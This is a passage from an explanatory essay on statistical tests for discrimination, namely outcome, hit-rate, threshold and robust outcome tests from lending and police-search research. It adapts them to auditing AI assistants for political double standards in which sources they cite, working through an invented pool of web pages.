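Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, ran a more careful version of the test. They compared borrowers with similar records, because a simple comparison of averages would mislead if one group had more highly qualified borrowers. A lender knows things about applicants that the records leave out. If it sets a higher bar for black applicants, the black borrowers it approves should be stronger on these unrecorded points than white borrowers with similar records, and should therefore default less often.

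The data covered nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989, all insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency whose programme serves relatively risky borrowers. By early 1993, 9.0% of the 1987 loans to black borrowers had ended in default, compared with 4.3% of those to white borrowers. Controlling for about 100 variables describing the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood reduced the difference to about two percentage points. Black borrowers still defaulted more often, the opposite of what the theory of biased lending predicted.

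Berkovec and colleagues concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread bias, but they listed several reservations. They estimated that leaving out credit history, the most obvious missing variable, had inflated the effect of race by as much as 40%, which was not enough to reverse the result.

Geoffrey Tootell, a Boston Fed economist who co-wrote its study, had already criticized the default approach in *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (1993). In the Boston data, minority applications were much more concentrated at the less creditworthy end. A bank that applied the same standard to everyone would therefore see more defaults among its minority borrowers.

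Tootell also argued that controlling for creditworthiness would not fix the test. If the analyst could control for everything the lender saw, borrowers of equal creditworthiness would default equally often, whatever their race. The discrimination would affect applicants in the range of creditworthiness where white applicants got loans and minority applicants did not, and default records contain no minority loans from that range.

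Suppose the bar in the invented pool is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B. The assistant cites pages of quality 0.95 from both sides, and they are equally accurate. It cites pages of quality 0.75 only from A, so the auditor has no cited B pages of that quality to compare them with. An auditor who adjusted perfectly for quality would therefore find no difference in accuracy and miss the double standard. The version of the test that Berkovec and colleagues used can detect discrimination only if the analyst's information is incomplete and the missing information is distributed in the same way in both groups.

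Yinger adds that lenders don't know everything either, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would help with the payments. If minority borrowers are less likely to have such help, they may default more often even though lenders held them to a higher bar. These studies also measured default by foreclosure, which is partly the lender's choice. A lender that foreclosed more quickly on black borrowers would raise their recorded default rate, so discrimination in foreclosure would hide discrimination in loan approval. A source audit has the same weakness if its fact-checkers forgive one side's errors more readily.

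Yinger's last objection is that lenders care about profit, which depends on how much they lose in each default as well as how often defaults happen. Yinger cites a study that found smaller expected losses on black borrowers' defaults, but Berkovec and colleagues found that losses on those defaults tended to be larger.

Both camps thus had an omitted-variable problem. Berkovec and colleagues acknowledge that if minority borrowers are also riskier in ways the data don't show, a study of defaults will tend to miss discrimination, while a study of refusals will tend to exaggerate it. The higher default rates were evidence against a double standard large enough to outweigh all the differences in risk. They did not rule out a smaller one or refute the Boston study.

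### Do drivers, or publishers, even out the averages?

Later researchers tried to estimate the bar itself, with methods such as the threshold test. An earlier proposal was that the averages are good enough in some settings, because people react to the decision-maker.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this idea to police searches for drugs. In their model, a driver who carries drugs gains *u* if the police don't search the car and loses *j* if they do. If the police search with probability γ, the expected gain from carrying drugs is:

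(1 − γ)*u* − γ*j*

This falls to zero when γ = *u* / (*u* + *j*). If *u* is 1 and *j* is 4, carrying drugs has no expected benefit once the police search 20% of such drivers. In a group with less to lose, where *j* is 1.5, the threshold is 40%.

In the model, the police search a group only if the chance of finding drugs is at least *t*, the probability that makes a search worthwhile. If the share of a group carrying drugs rose above *t*, officers would search all its members, and carrying would no longer be worth the risk. If the share fell below *t*, officers would leave the group alone, and more of its members would start carrying. The share therefore settles at *t* in every group that the police can tell apart. They may search 20% of one group and 40% of another, but they will find drugs in the same share of searches of each group unless they apply a different *t* to each race.

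In this equilibrium, no driver is far above the bar. The average search has the same chance of success as the marginal one, so infra-marginality disappears and Becker's comparison works. The analyst doesn't need any information about the drivers except their race.

Knowles and colleagues tested the model on 1,590 searches along Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. The state police had agreed to keep these records when they settled a lawsuit about racial profiling. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches, although in a survey, they made up 18% of motorists on the road. Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against black drivers. Officers found drugs in only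 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, which indicates prejudice under the model, but there were just 97 such searches.

The result for black drivers did not extend to the rest of the state. In *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Sanga (2009) first replicated it for Interstate 95, which accounted for about a third of the Maryland State Police's searches. Sanga then analysed all the searches.

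| Maryland State Police searches | Drugs found, black drivers | Drugs found, white drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All roads, 1995–99 | 29.4% | 35.2% |
| All roads, 1995–2006 | 27.9% | 38.0% |
| Interstate 95 only, 1995–2006 | 26.1% | 27.7% |

If the model is right, the statewide figures indicate bias against black drivers. The location of the search explained about a fifth of the gap over the longer period. Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behaviour on Interstate 95 because the lawsuit was mainly about that road.

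These figures measure prejudice only if drivers behave as the model assumes. Simoiu and colleagues mention the objection that every driver would have to know exactly how likely a search was. Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that if the police are too busy to stop everyone, some groups might carry drugs all the time, whatever the officers do. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, a response with the same main title, extended the model to offenders whom the police often don't see and to offences of differing severity. In the extended model, the Interstate 95 data fitted prejudice against black men, no prejudice or prejudice in the other direction, depending on the equilibrium. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, defended the approach by showing that it also works when officers differ in their prejudices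 and drivers can change some of their characteristics to avoid searches, though drivers still have to respond to the risk of a search.

The argument works in a source audit only if publishers respond to assistants until every cited page is just accurate enough to meet the bar. A publisher whose pages are well above the bar gains no additional citations from the extra accuracy. If it cared only about citations, it would spend less on checking facts until its pages just met the bar. In the base case, the 800 pages of quality 0.95 would fall to 0.70. Publishers below the bar would either improve their pages to 0.70 or give up on citations. The average accuracy of each side's cited pages would then equal the bar applied to that side.

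Publishers seem unlikely to adjust their accuracy to an assistant's bar for citing them. Newspapers check facts for their readers and to avoid libel suits, whatever assistants do, and many web pages are older than the assistants that cite them. Publishers would also struggle to learn where the bar is. Chen and Koudas found that citations vary a lot between identical runs, so a page can gain or lose them without any change in its accuracy. Publishers can respond to assistants in other ways, such as adding blocks of frequently asked questions or keeping their pages out of Google's summaries, but these change a page's format or availability rather than its accuracy.

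Auditors could check whether accuracy evens out across different kinds of sources. The model of Knowles and colleagues predicts equal success rates across every characteristic that officers take into account, including the driver's sex. If an assistant paid attention to whether a source was a newspaper or a blog, and to its place in the search results, the cited pages should likewise be equally accurate across those groups. The scores in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* hint that they aren't, because cited websites missing from the first page of ordinary results scored slightly higher than those on it. Ratings of whole websites are weak evidence about the accuracy of single pages, but they give auditors no reason to assume that publishers have solved the infra-marginality problem.

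### Comparing several assistants

Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang proposed another way around infra-marginality in 2006. Their test, which Simoiu and colleagues describe briefly, compares officers of different races. White officers may be more willing than black officers to search cars, without either group being prejudiced. In that case, white officers should search both white and black drivers more often than black officers do, and find contraband less often on both because they search on weaker evidence. If white officers have a higher search rate or find rate than black officers for drivers of one race but a lower one for drivers of the other, at least one group of officers is treating the races differently.

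The test can't identify which group that is, and it can't detect a prejudice that all the officers share, which is a practical concern. The economist Patrick Mason applied a different test to Florida Highway Patrol data and found evidence of bias against black male and Latino drivers among all groups of officers.

A counterpart for citations would compare assistants instead of officers. Suppose pairs of assistants choose from the invented pool.

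| Bars of the two assistants | A pages cited | B pages cited | What the ranking suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for both sides; 0.80 for both sides | 80%; 60% | 50%; 20% | No relative bias |
| 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B; 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B | 80%; 60% | 20%; 50% | Relative bias |
| 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B; 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B | 80%; 100% | 20%; 50% | No relative bias |

The accuracy of the cited pages leads to the same conclusions. When the two assistants favour opposite sides, their ranking reverses from one side to the other, which reveals a difference between them. When both favour A, their ranking stays the same, because one assistant is more lenient than the other towards both sides. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so a shared bias is plausible. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all passed this test, they might be equally fair or equally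 unfair.

The assistants would also have to choose from the same pages. Miyazaki and Thompson found that their sources overlap very little in everyday use, so an auditor would have to give every assistant an identical list of search results.

With identical lists, the auditor could learn more from assistants that differ in leniency. *An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (2022) uses a related idea for police officers, estimating how many additional finds come from additional searches. In the invented pool, an assistant with a bar of 0.70 for both sides cites 200 more A pages and 300 more B pages than one with a bar of 0.80. The accuracy of these extra pages follows from the totals:

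- side A: (800 × 0.90 − 600 × 0.95) / 200 = 0.75
- side B: (500 × 0.83 − 200 × 0.95) / 300 = 0.75

The extra pages are equally accurate, although average accuracy across all cited pages differs by seven points. The calculation works only if the lenient assistant cites every page the strict one does, plus others of lower quality.

It can also show how serious infra-marginality is in practice. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found that Texas highway troopers' search rates were unrelated to how often their searches yielded contraband. Additional searches were apparently about as productive as the rest, so average success rates may be a reasonable guide to the marginal rates there. If an assistant's accuracy stayed the same when it cited more pages, infra-marginality would be less of a concern.

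Even the marginal pages can mislead if the assistant considers something besides accuracy. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the other factor is unrelated to group membership. Suppose an assistant requires a quality of 0.70 from pages that answer the question directly and 0.90 from pages that don't, whichever side they come from. Half of each side's pages answer directly. If A has many pages near 0.90 and few near 0.70, while B has the reverse, most of A's marginal pages will be indirect answers of quality 0.90, and most of B's will be direct answers of quality 0.70. A's marginal pages are then more accurate, as if A had faced a higher bar, even though the assistant ignored which side each page was on. To avoid this error, the auditor has to compare pages that answer the question equally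 directly, which requires knowing what the assistant considered besides accuracy.

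## Can the bar itself be estimated?

The accuracy of cited pages depends on both the bar and how far the pages exceed it, and an auditor who sees only the average can't separate the two. In 2017 Simoiu and colleagues published the threshold test, a statistical model meant to separate them. It estimates each group's bar together with its risk distribution, which describes how many members of the group have each probability of a successful outcome. They built it for police searches, where success means finding contraband.

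### From two rates to a threshold

The analyst needs three counts for each race in each police department: stops, searches, and searches that found contraband. The counts give two rates, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed (the hit rate). The model describes how officers could have produced them:

1. An officer stops a driver and judges that the driver has a probability *p* of carrying contraband. The model draws *p* from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each race in each department has its own curve, with a mean φ and a second parameter λ, which is larger when the drivers are more alike.
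2. The officer searches the car if *p* is at least *t*, the threshold for drivers of that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability *p*.

Whatever the officer noticed is already part of *p*, so the analyst doesn't have to measure it. For *n* stops, *S* searches and *H* finds, the likelihood for one race in one department is:

Binomial(*S*; *n*, Pr(*p* ≥ *t*)) × Binomial(*H*; *S*, E[*p* | *p* ≥ *t*])

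The left factor is the probability of *S* searches in *n* stops, if each driver's chance of being searched is the share of the curve above the threshold. The right factor is the probability of *H* finds in *S* searches, if each search succeeds with the average *p* of the drivers above the threshold. Multiplying these factors over all races and departments gives the likelihood of the dataset.

Each race in each department has three unknowns (φ, λ and *t*), and the two observed rates aren't enough to determine them. In the invented pool, for example, the assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to side B and cites 50% of its pages, and 83% of the claims on the cited pages are correct. A different pool, with 500 pages of quality 0.83 and 500 of quality 0.75, would give the same two rates with a bar of 0.80.

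Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by restricting how the curves can differ:

- log-odds of φ = race effect + department effect
- logarithm of λ = race effect + department effect

In the model, the difference in average risk between black and white drivers, measured in log-odds, is the same in every department. Only the thresholds can vary freely. With *D* departments and *R* races, this leaves 2(*D* + *R* − 1) + *DR* unknowns for 2*DR* observed rates. For 100 departments and four races, there are 800 rates and 606 unknowns, compared with 1,200 unknowns without the restriction.

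The model is also hierarchical. For each race, it treats the departments' thresholds as draws from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. If a department stopped few Asian drivers, the model pulls its estimate of the department's threshold for them towards the average of the other departments.

Simoiu and colleagues fit the model by Bayesian inference. They start with broad assumptions about each unknown, called priors, such as that the thresholds lie between about 2% and 98%. A program then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that agree with both the priors and the data. Each threshold's estimate is the average of its draws, and its credible interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of them.

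### 4.5 million stops in North Carolina

North Carolina's records covered 9.5 million traffic stops from 2009 to 2014. Simoiu and colleagues left out the state patrol, whose officers searched far less often and found less when they did, and kept the 100 largest local departments, with 4.5 million stops. Officers in those departments searched 4.1% of drivers and found contraband in 29% of the searches.

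| Driver's race | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The thresholds are averages over the departments, weighted by each department's number of stops. By these estimates, officers searched black and Hispanic drivers at less than half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. The difference between the thresholds for black and white drivers is much larger than their hit rates of 29% and 32% would suggest.

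The outcome test and the threshold test give different results for Asian drivers. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, which suggests discrimination under the outcome test. But the estimated thresholds for the two groups are close and their intervals overlap, and officers searched Asian drivers less often than white drivers.

The tests can also give conflicting results within a single department. In 57 of the 100 departments, search rates and hit rates both pointed to discrimination against black drivers. In 42, one rate pointed to discrimination against black drivers and the other to discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

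Raleigh was one of the 42. Its police searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, the higher hit rate for black drivers suggests that officers were harder on white drivers. But the threshold test estimated the bar at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the model, a few black drivers were very likely to carry contraband, which raised the hit rate. The share of drivers with a probability above 20% was four times as high among black drivers as among white drivers.

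Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test here. All the tests indicate that Raleigh's police discriminated against Hispanic drivers, so the hit rate for black drivers is the odd result. Strong bias against white drivers would also contradict earlier research. These two arguments rest on plausibility, but the third uses further data. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search because an officer saw suspected contraband, and 52% of such searches succeeded. That would explain the presence of a group of high-risk drivers, although part of the threefold difference reflects the higher overall search rate for black drivers.

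### What the checks covered

The fitted model reproduced the search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates to within about 2.9. So the model can describe the data, but a wrong combination of thresholds and curves might describe them equally well.

Simoiu and colleagues used the other checks to test innocent explanations. Officers may search more readily at night, for example, and stop more black drivers then. The researchers therefore ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and sex, and the thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers were lower every time. Legal rules could also matter, because officers need less evidence to search people on probation. The gap remained when the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those that probation might explain. The thresholds rose, as expected under a stricter legal standard, to 40% for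 white drivers, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for black drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues also ran a placebo test, replacing race with the day of the week and then with the season. The estimated thresholds hardly differed, as they should if officers apply about the same standard all year. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched black and Hispanic drivers, because the records don't include the suspected offence. A lower bar for cocaine than for marijuana could produce a racial gap without discrimination.

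### A faster version, and a use in medicine

Each of these checks requires fitting the model again. In a 2018 paper, Pierson and colleagues cut the fitting time for one dataset from nearly two hours to 42 seconds by replacing the beta distribution with a family of curves they call discriminant distributions.

In their version, a share φ of pedestrians carry weapons. Officers see a signal from each person, and the signals of people with and without weapons follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are δ apart. Let *x* be the signal at which an officer decides to frisk, and *T*(*x*) the share of a standard bell curve above *x*. Then:

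- frisk rate = (1 − φ) × *T*(*x*) + φ × *T*(*x* − δ)
- hit rate = φ × *T*(*x* − δ) / frisk rate

A computer can evaluate these expressions much faster than the corresponding ones for beta distributions. Pierson and colleagues applied the new version of the model to 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2008 to 2012. The estimated thresholds for frisking black and Hispanic people were consistently lower than those for white people in the same precinct. The new model's thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the original model.

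The paper also extends the test to decisions where the analyst has data only on the people chosen. Police record whom they stop, for example, but not whom they let walk past. Pierson and colleagues used census data to estimate how many people of each race officers encountered, and applied the test to about 723,000 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Since residents are an imperfect guide to who is on the street, they varied the white share from half to twice the census figure. The estimated threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for stopping white people, and between 0.8% and 1.2% for stopping black people. The estimates were stable partly because officers found weapons much more often when they stopped white people.

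During the pandemic, health officials watched the positivity rate, the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive. A higher rate among minorities suggested that they were getting too few tests. This outcome test can mislead if one group has more infections. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, applied the threshold test to counties in Indiana instead of police departments, and estimated how likely an infection had to be before a person got a test. A higher threshold harms the group that faces it, as with loans and citations.

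Police can't search more drivers than they stop, but a county can carry out more tests than it has residents, because a person can take several. Pierson therefore made one change to the model, replacing the binomial distribution for the number of tests with a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit.

The estimated thresholds were 10% for Hispanic residents, 4% for black residents and 3% for white residents. Half the counties lacked ethnicity data for about half of their cases and tests, so Pierson processed the records in three ways. The order of the groups never changed, but the Hispanic threshold ranged from 10% to 17%, so the ranking was more reliable here than the level of any one threshold.

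### How much of the answer comes from the model?

The main objection is that data alone don't determine the thresholds. In the hypothetical police searches that Simoiu and colleagues describe, the threshold for the first group is 30%, and an analyst would see the same search rates and hit rates whether the threshold for the second group was 35% or 25%. Which group is discriminated against depends on which risk distributions are correct.

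The threshold test chooses between such accounts by assuming a shape for the curves and a pattern in how they differ between departments. Gaebler and Goel concede that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't identify them. Goel helped to develop both versions of the test, which makes the concession more credible.

An auditor who assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of quality can rule out the true bar. Suppose the auditor assumes that the quality of side A's pages is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. In the invented pool, the fair assistant cites 80% of A's pages, and they are 90% accurate. Pages spread evenly above a bar of 0.70 could average 0.90 only if the best of them had a quality of 1.10, which is impossible. The auditor would conclude that A's bar was at least 0.80, when it was really 0.70.

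The published checks answer only part of this objection. Broader priors didn't change the main results in North Carolina. The agreement between the two versions in New York is better evidence, since the versions use different curves. But discriminant distributions can approximate many beta distributions fairly closely, and both versions assume that the groups' curves differ in the same way everywhere.

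Both papers also ran the test on artificial stops in which officers' thresholds varied from stop to stop. The racial gaps persisted. But the artificial drivers were drawn from the curves the model had already estimated, so the model's assumption about the curves' shape was guaranteed to hold. The researchers also added the same amount of variation for every race. Pierson and colleagues found that more variation lowers the estimated thresholds, so if officers judge one group less consistently than another, the test could show a difference in thresholds where none exists.

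*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) describes a related problem with average outcomes. If decisions about one group are noisier, two groups with the same distribution of benefits and the same threshold for joining a programme can still have different average benefits among those selected.

Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, tries to assume less. The method lets an officer's threshold vary randomly and doesn't assume a shape for the risk distribution. It does assume that the officer's preferences stay the same while the mix of drivers changes over time. It compares stops at different times to test whether any single set of preferences could explain the searches of both races. Often the data only narrow the possible preferences to a range. Of the 50 officers in Nashville who conducted the most searches, six failed the test at the 5% level. We would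 expect two or three to fail one such test by chance, even if none were biased.

Meyer and Gonzalez (2024), in *Detecting Bias in Traffic Searches*, do not model the thresholds. They consider every possible number of unsearched drivers who carried contraband, assuming only that officers do at least as well as chance. In Durham, North Carolina, their formulas imply that police searched at least 6.3% of innocent black drivers and at most 3.6% of innocent white drivers. In 10 of 14 state police forces, no possible number would make the search rates for innocent black and white drivers equal.

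Meyer and Gonzalez interpret different search rates among innocent people as a difference in thresholds, but one threshold can also produce different rates if the groups' risk distributions differ. The same problem arises with the fair assistant in the invented pool. If an auditor checks one claim on every page, about 170 of A's pages and 310 of B's will fail. The assistant cites 80 of those A pages (47%) and 85 of the B pages (27%), although it applies the same bar to both. The method avoids assumptions about the curves, but it measures how often the assistant cites pages that fail the check rather than where it sets the bar.

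### A threshold test for sources

There appears to be no published threshold test of AI citations as of December 2026, so this design is a proposal. The parts of the model correspond as follows.

| Traffic stops | Citations |
|---|---|
| Department | Topic or assistant |
| Stopped driver | Candidate page |
| Driver's race | Page's side |
| Search | Citation |
| Contraband found | Checked claim correct |
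| Risk distribution | Quality distribution |
| Search threshold | Quality bar |

An auditor would record how many candidate pages each side had on each topic and how many the assistant cited, then check one randomly chosen claim on each cited page. Existing audits already follow part of this design. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compares three assistants with Google News on 24 topics. Relative to Google News, GPT-4o-Mini emphasized right-leaning sources more, while Gemini 2.0 Flash tilted modestly left. The audit measures exposure and does not estimate a bar. A threshold test would also need the candidate pages and the accuracy-check results.

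Two sides are too few for the original model. With 24 topics, it would have 98 unknowns and only 96 observed rates, so the data could not determine the bars without help from the priors. Adding topics would never close the gap of two. Adding a third group of sources, such as news agencies or government websites, would give 124 unknowns and 144 rates, although having more rates than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the data determine the bars.

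A better solution would be to give several assistants identical search results. Each side's quality distribution would then be the same for every assistant, and only the bars could differ. The two sides' distributions have four parameters in total, and each assistant adds two bars and four observed rates, so three assistants would give 12 rates and 10 unknowns. Police researchers can't do this because they can't send the same drivers past every department.

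The assistants would have to judge quality in the same way but differ in leniency, because an assistant that cites the same pages as another adds no new information. Yang found that models from one company cite similar sources, so a dozen models from three companies may provide little more information than one model from each.

If topics replace departments, the weakest assumption is that the sides' quality distributions differ in the same way on every topic. One side's outlets may report carefully on taxes and carelessly on vaccines, while the other side's do the reverse. The model allows only one difference in average quality, so the remaining variation would appear as differences in the estimated bars. An assistant that applies the same bar throughout could then appear to have a double standard on both topics, in opposite directions. Auditors could reduce this risk by grouping topics on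 which the sides' outlets have similar records for accuracy.

Pages also compete with each other for citations, whereas an officer who searches one car can still search the next. An assistant that usually cites three pages will pass over a good fourth one, so the effective bar rises when a search returns many good pages. If B's best pages tend to appear alongside strong pages from A, B will seem to face a higher bar. The same would happen if B's pages ranked low in the search results.

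Unequal noise is another likely problem, because an assistant may judge unfamiliar outlets less consistently than well-known ones. If most of the unfamiliar outlets are on side B, the test will tend to underestimate B's bar and could miss a double standard against B. Because many pages come from the same few outlets, the model's credible intervals will also be too narrow unless the model allows for similarities among an outlet's pages.

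Source auditors have one advantage over police researchers because they can check more than one claim on a page. The share of cited pages where two checked claims are both correct depends on how much quality varies among those pages, so it provides a third observed rate for each side. The two possible pools for side B had bars of 0.70 and 0.80 but the same citation rate and accuracy. Both claims would be correct on 69.9% of the cited pages in the original pool and 68.9% in the alternative one. Telling the pools apart would take well over 1,000 cited pages, or more claims per page.

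For assistants such as Gemini, whose API doesn't return the uncited pages, an auditor could use the extension that Pierson and colleagues built for police stops. The auditor would have to estimate each side's share of the candidate pages, perhaps by running the same queries through another search tool. Different search tools return very different pages, so this estimate may be less accurate than a census. Errors in the estimate may also affect the results more if the two sides' cited pages are about equally accurate.

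Before trusting the test, auditors could try it on citations whose bars they know. They could have a simple program cite real candidate pages with accuracy ratings, first using a bar of 0.70 for both sides, then 0.70 for one side and 0.80 for the other. Because the pages would be real, their quality wouldn't automatically follow the model's curves. If the test can't distinguish the two cases, auditors can't use it to determine whether an assistant has a double standard.

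## When are two simple rates enough?

The threshold test estimates how high each bar is, but only by assuming a shape for the quality distributions. Gaebler and Goel found a rule that needs a weaker assumption and answers a narrower question, namely which group faced the higher bar. Their robust outcome test, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in March 2025, combines the benchmark test and the outcome test. For citations it works like this:

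- If the assistant cites a smaller share of B's candidate pages than of A's, and B's cited pages are more accurate, then B faced the higher bar.
- If both differences run the other way, A faced the higher bar.
- In any other case, there is no verdict.

An auditor has to count each side's candidate pages and check claims on the cited ones, but doesn't have to judge the pages the assistant rejected.

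In the base case, the citation rates suggest a higher bar for B and the accuracy figures suggest a higher bar for A, so there is no verdict. This is correct, because the bar is 0.70 for both.

If the assistant raises B's bar to 0.90 and leaves A's at 0.70, it cites only B's 200 best pages, which are 20% of B's pool and 95% accurate. For A, it cites 80% of the pool, and those pages are 90% accurate. B has the lower citation rate and the higher accuracy, so the test correctly detects a double standard against B.

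### What the two sides' pages must look like

Gaebler and Goel prove that a verdict is correct if the two quality distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property. The property means that the mix of pages shifts steadily towards one side as quality rises. In the invented pool, B supplies 71% of the pages at quality 0.55, 60% at 0.75 and 25% at 0.95. B's share falls at each step, so the pool has the property. The pool would not have it if B's share fell and then rose again.

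To write this as a formula, let *f*<sub>A</sub>(*q*) and *f*<sub>B</sub>(*q*) be the proportions of each side's pages that have quality *q*. The property requires that the ratio

*f*<sub>B</sub>(*q*) / *f*<sub>A</sub>(*q*)

never changes direction as *q* rises. In the pool it goes from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.33. The ratio and B's share of the pages always move together, because

Pr(B | *q*) / Pr(A | *q*) = (*N*<sub>B</sub> / *N*<sub>A</sub>) × *f*<sub>B</sub>(*q*) / *f*<sub>A</sub>(*q*)

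where *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of candidate pages. If one side has more pages, every ratio changes by the same factor, so the size of each side doesn't matter.

The result appeared as Proposition 1 in Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint and as Theorem 1 in the journal. Applied to citations, it assumes that Pr(B | *q*) never changes direction as *q* rises, and that both sides have pages at every quality between 0 and 1. Then if

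1. 0 < Pr(cited | B) < Pr(cited | A), and
2. Pr(claim correct | cited, B) > Pr(claim correct | cited, A),

it follows that *t*<sub>A</sub> < *t*<sub>B</sub>.

This version doesn't strictly cover the invented pool, which has only three levels of quality. Gaebler and Goel prove a more general theorem that does cover it in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Where there is no sharp bar, the theorem requires decision-makers to be similarly sensitive to quality in both groups. An assistant that judges one side's outlets much more erratically than the other's might not meet that condition.

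### Why agreement settles the direction

The proof shows that if B's bar is no higher than A's, the two tests can't both point to a higher bar for B.

If the property holds, one side has the better pages in a strong sense. Whatever the bar, at least as large a share of that side's pages clears it, and the pages that clear it are at least as accurate on average. There are two possibilities:

- **B has the better pages.** Under A's bar, the assistant would cite at least as large a share of B's pages as of A's. B's actual bar is the same or lower, which can only add citations. So B can't have the lower citation rate.
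- **A has the better pages.** Under A's bar, A's cited pages would be at least as accurate as B's. Lowering B's bar can only let in weaker pages. So B's cited pages can't be the more accurate ones.

In both cases, one of the two signs of a higher bar for B is missing. If an auditor finds both signs, B's bar must be higher. The auditor can conclude this without knowing which side has the better pages, and so without knowing which test to trust.

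One of the tests must be right in this sense. In the base case, the benchmark test wrongly suggests that B faced a higher bar, and the outcome test correctly does not. The outcome test is wrong about whether A faced a higher bar.

The verdicts for nine combinations of bars in the invented pool show what the rule can detect.

| | Bar of 0.50 for B | Bar of 0.70 for B | Bar of 0.90 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
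| **Bar of 0.50 for A** | No verdict | No verdict | Higher bar for B |
| **Bar of 0.70 for A** | Higher bar for A | No verdict | Higher bar for B |
| **Bar of 0.90 for A** | Higher bar for A | No verdict | No verdict |

The test identifies four of the six double standards here and raises no false alarms. The outcome test alone would identify five, but it would also wrongly report a double standard when both sides face the same bar of 0.50 or 0.70.

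In one of the missed cases, the assistant's bar is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. It still cites 60% of A's pages and 50% of B's, because A's pages are much better on average. Gaebler and Goel found more generally that when one group is much stronger than the other, the test detects only severe double standards. An assistant that gets no verdict may therefore be fair or unfair.

A verdict also doesn't show how large the double standard is. With A's bar at 0.70, any bar for B above 0.75 and up to 0.95 would produce the same citation rates and accuracy.

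### Does the property hold in real data?

Gaebler and Goel looked for the property in four kinds of decision.

| Decision | People | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform in 2021 | Default |
| Bail | About 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013–14 | Rearrest within two years |
| Police searches | 1.1 million stops of pedestrians in New York in 2011–12 | Carrying a weapon |
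| Law school admission | About 23,000 students who enrolled in 1991 | Passing the bar exam |

They estimated each person's probability of the outcome, sorted people into ten bands by that probability, and calculated the racial mix of each band. They did this separately for Black and white people and for Hispanic and white people. In all eight comparisons, the mix shifted in one direction across the bands, though not perfectly.

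The estimates are rough because the researchers had repayment data only for people who received a loan, and weapon data only for people an officer frisked. They also lacked some of the information the decision-makers had. A lender with more information could better separate good applicants from bad ones, perhaps more so in one group than in another, and then the pattern might not hold.

Since the property held only approximately, Gaebler and Goel simulated decisions on the same data to see how much this mattered. They ran both tests across the full range of threshold combinations for the two races. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive. When they were unequal and the test was conclusive, it nearly always identified the correct group as the one discriminated against. The outcome test alone often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against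 the group that the simulated decisions favoured. The robust test was often inconclusive on the law school data, where the gap in average success between the groups was especially large.

These simulations suggest that departures from the property are not a major concern when they are about as large as those in the four datasets. They don't show that departures would be that small for web pages from opposing political sides.

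### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops from 2022, made by 56 California agencies that each had at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people. They excluded stops made because of a warrant, probation or parole, where officers have less discretion. Because a search is a burden, it is a sign of discrimination against a group if officers search its members more often but find contraband less often when they do.

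The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. It was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

The robust test reports discrimination only when the outcome test does too, so it can't find discrimination that the outcome test misses. In California, it removed most of the outcome test's findings of discrimination against white people, in agencies where searches of white people turned up contraband less often but officers also searched them less often. Gaebler and Goel consider those findings implausible in light of earlier research. That is a weak argument on its own, since we shouldn't trust a test just because it confirms what researchers expected. The theorem is a better reason to prefer the robust test, but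 the researchers couldn't check the theorem's assumption in California, where officers record many details only when they search someone.

### A conference where the tests disagreed

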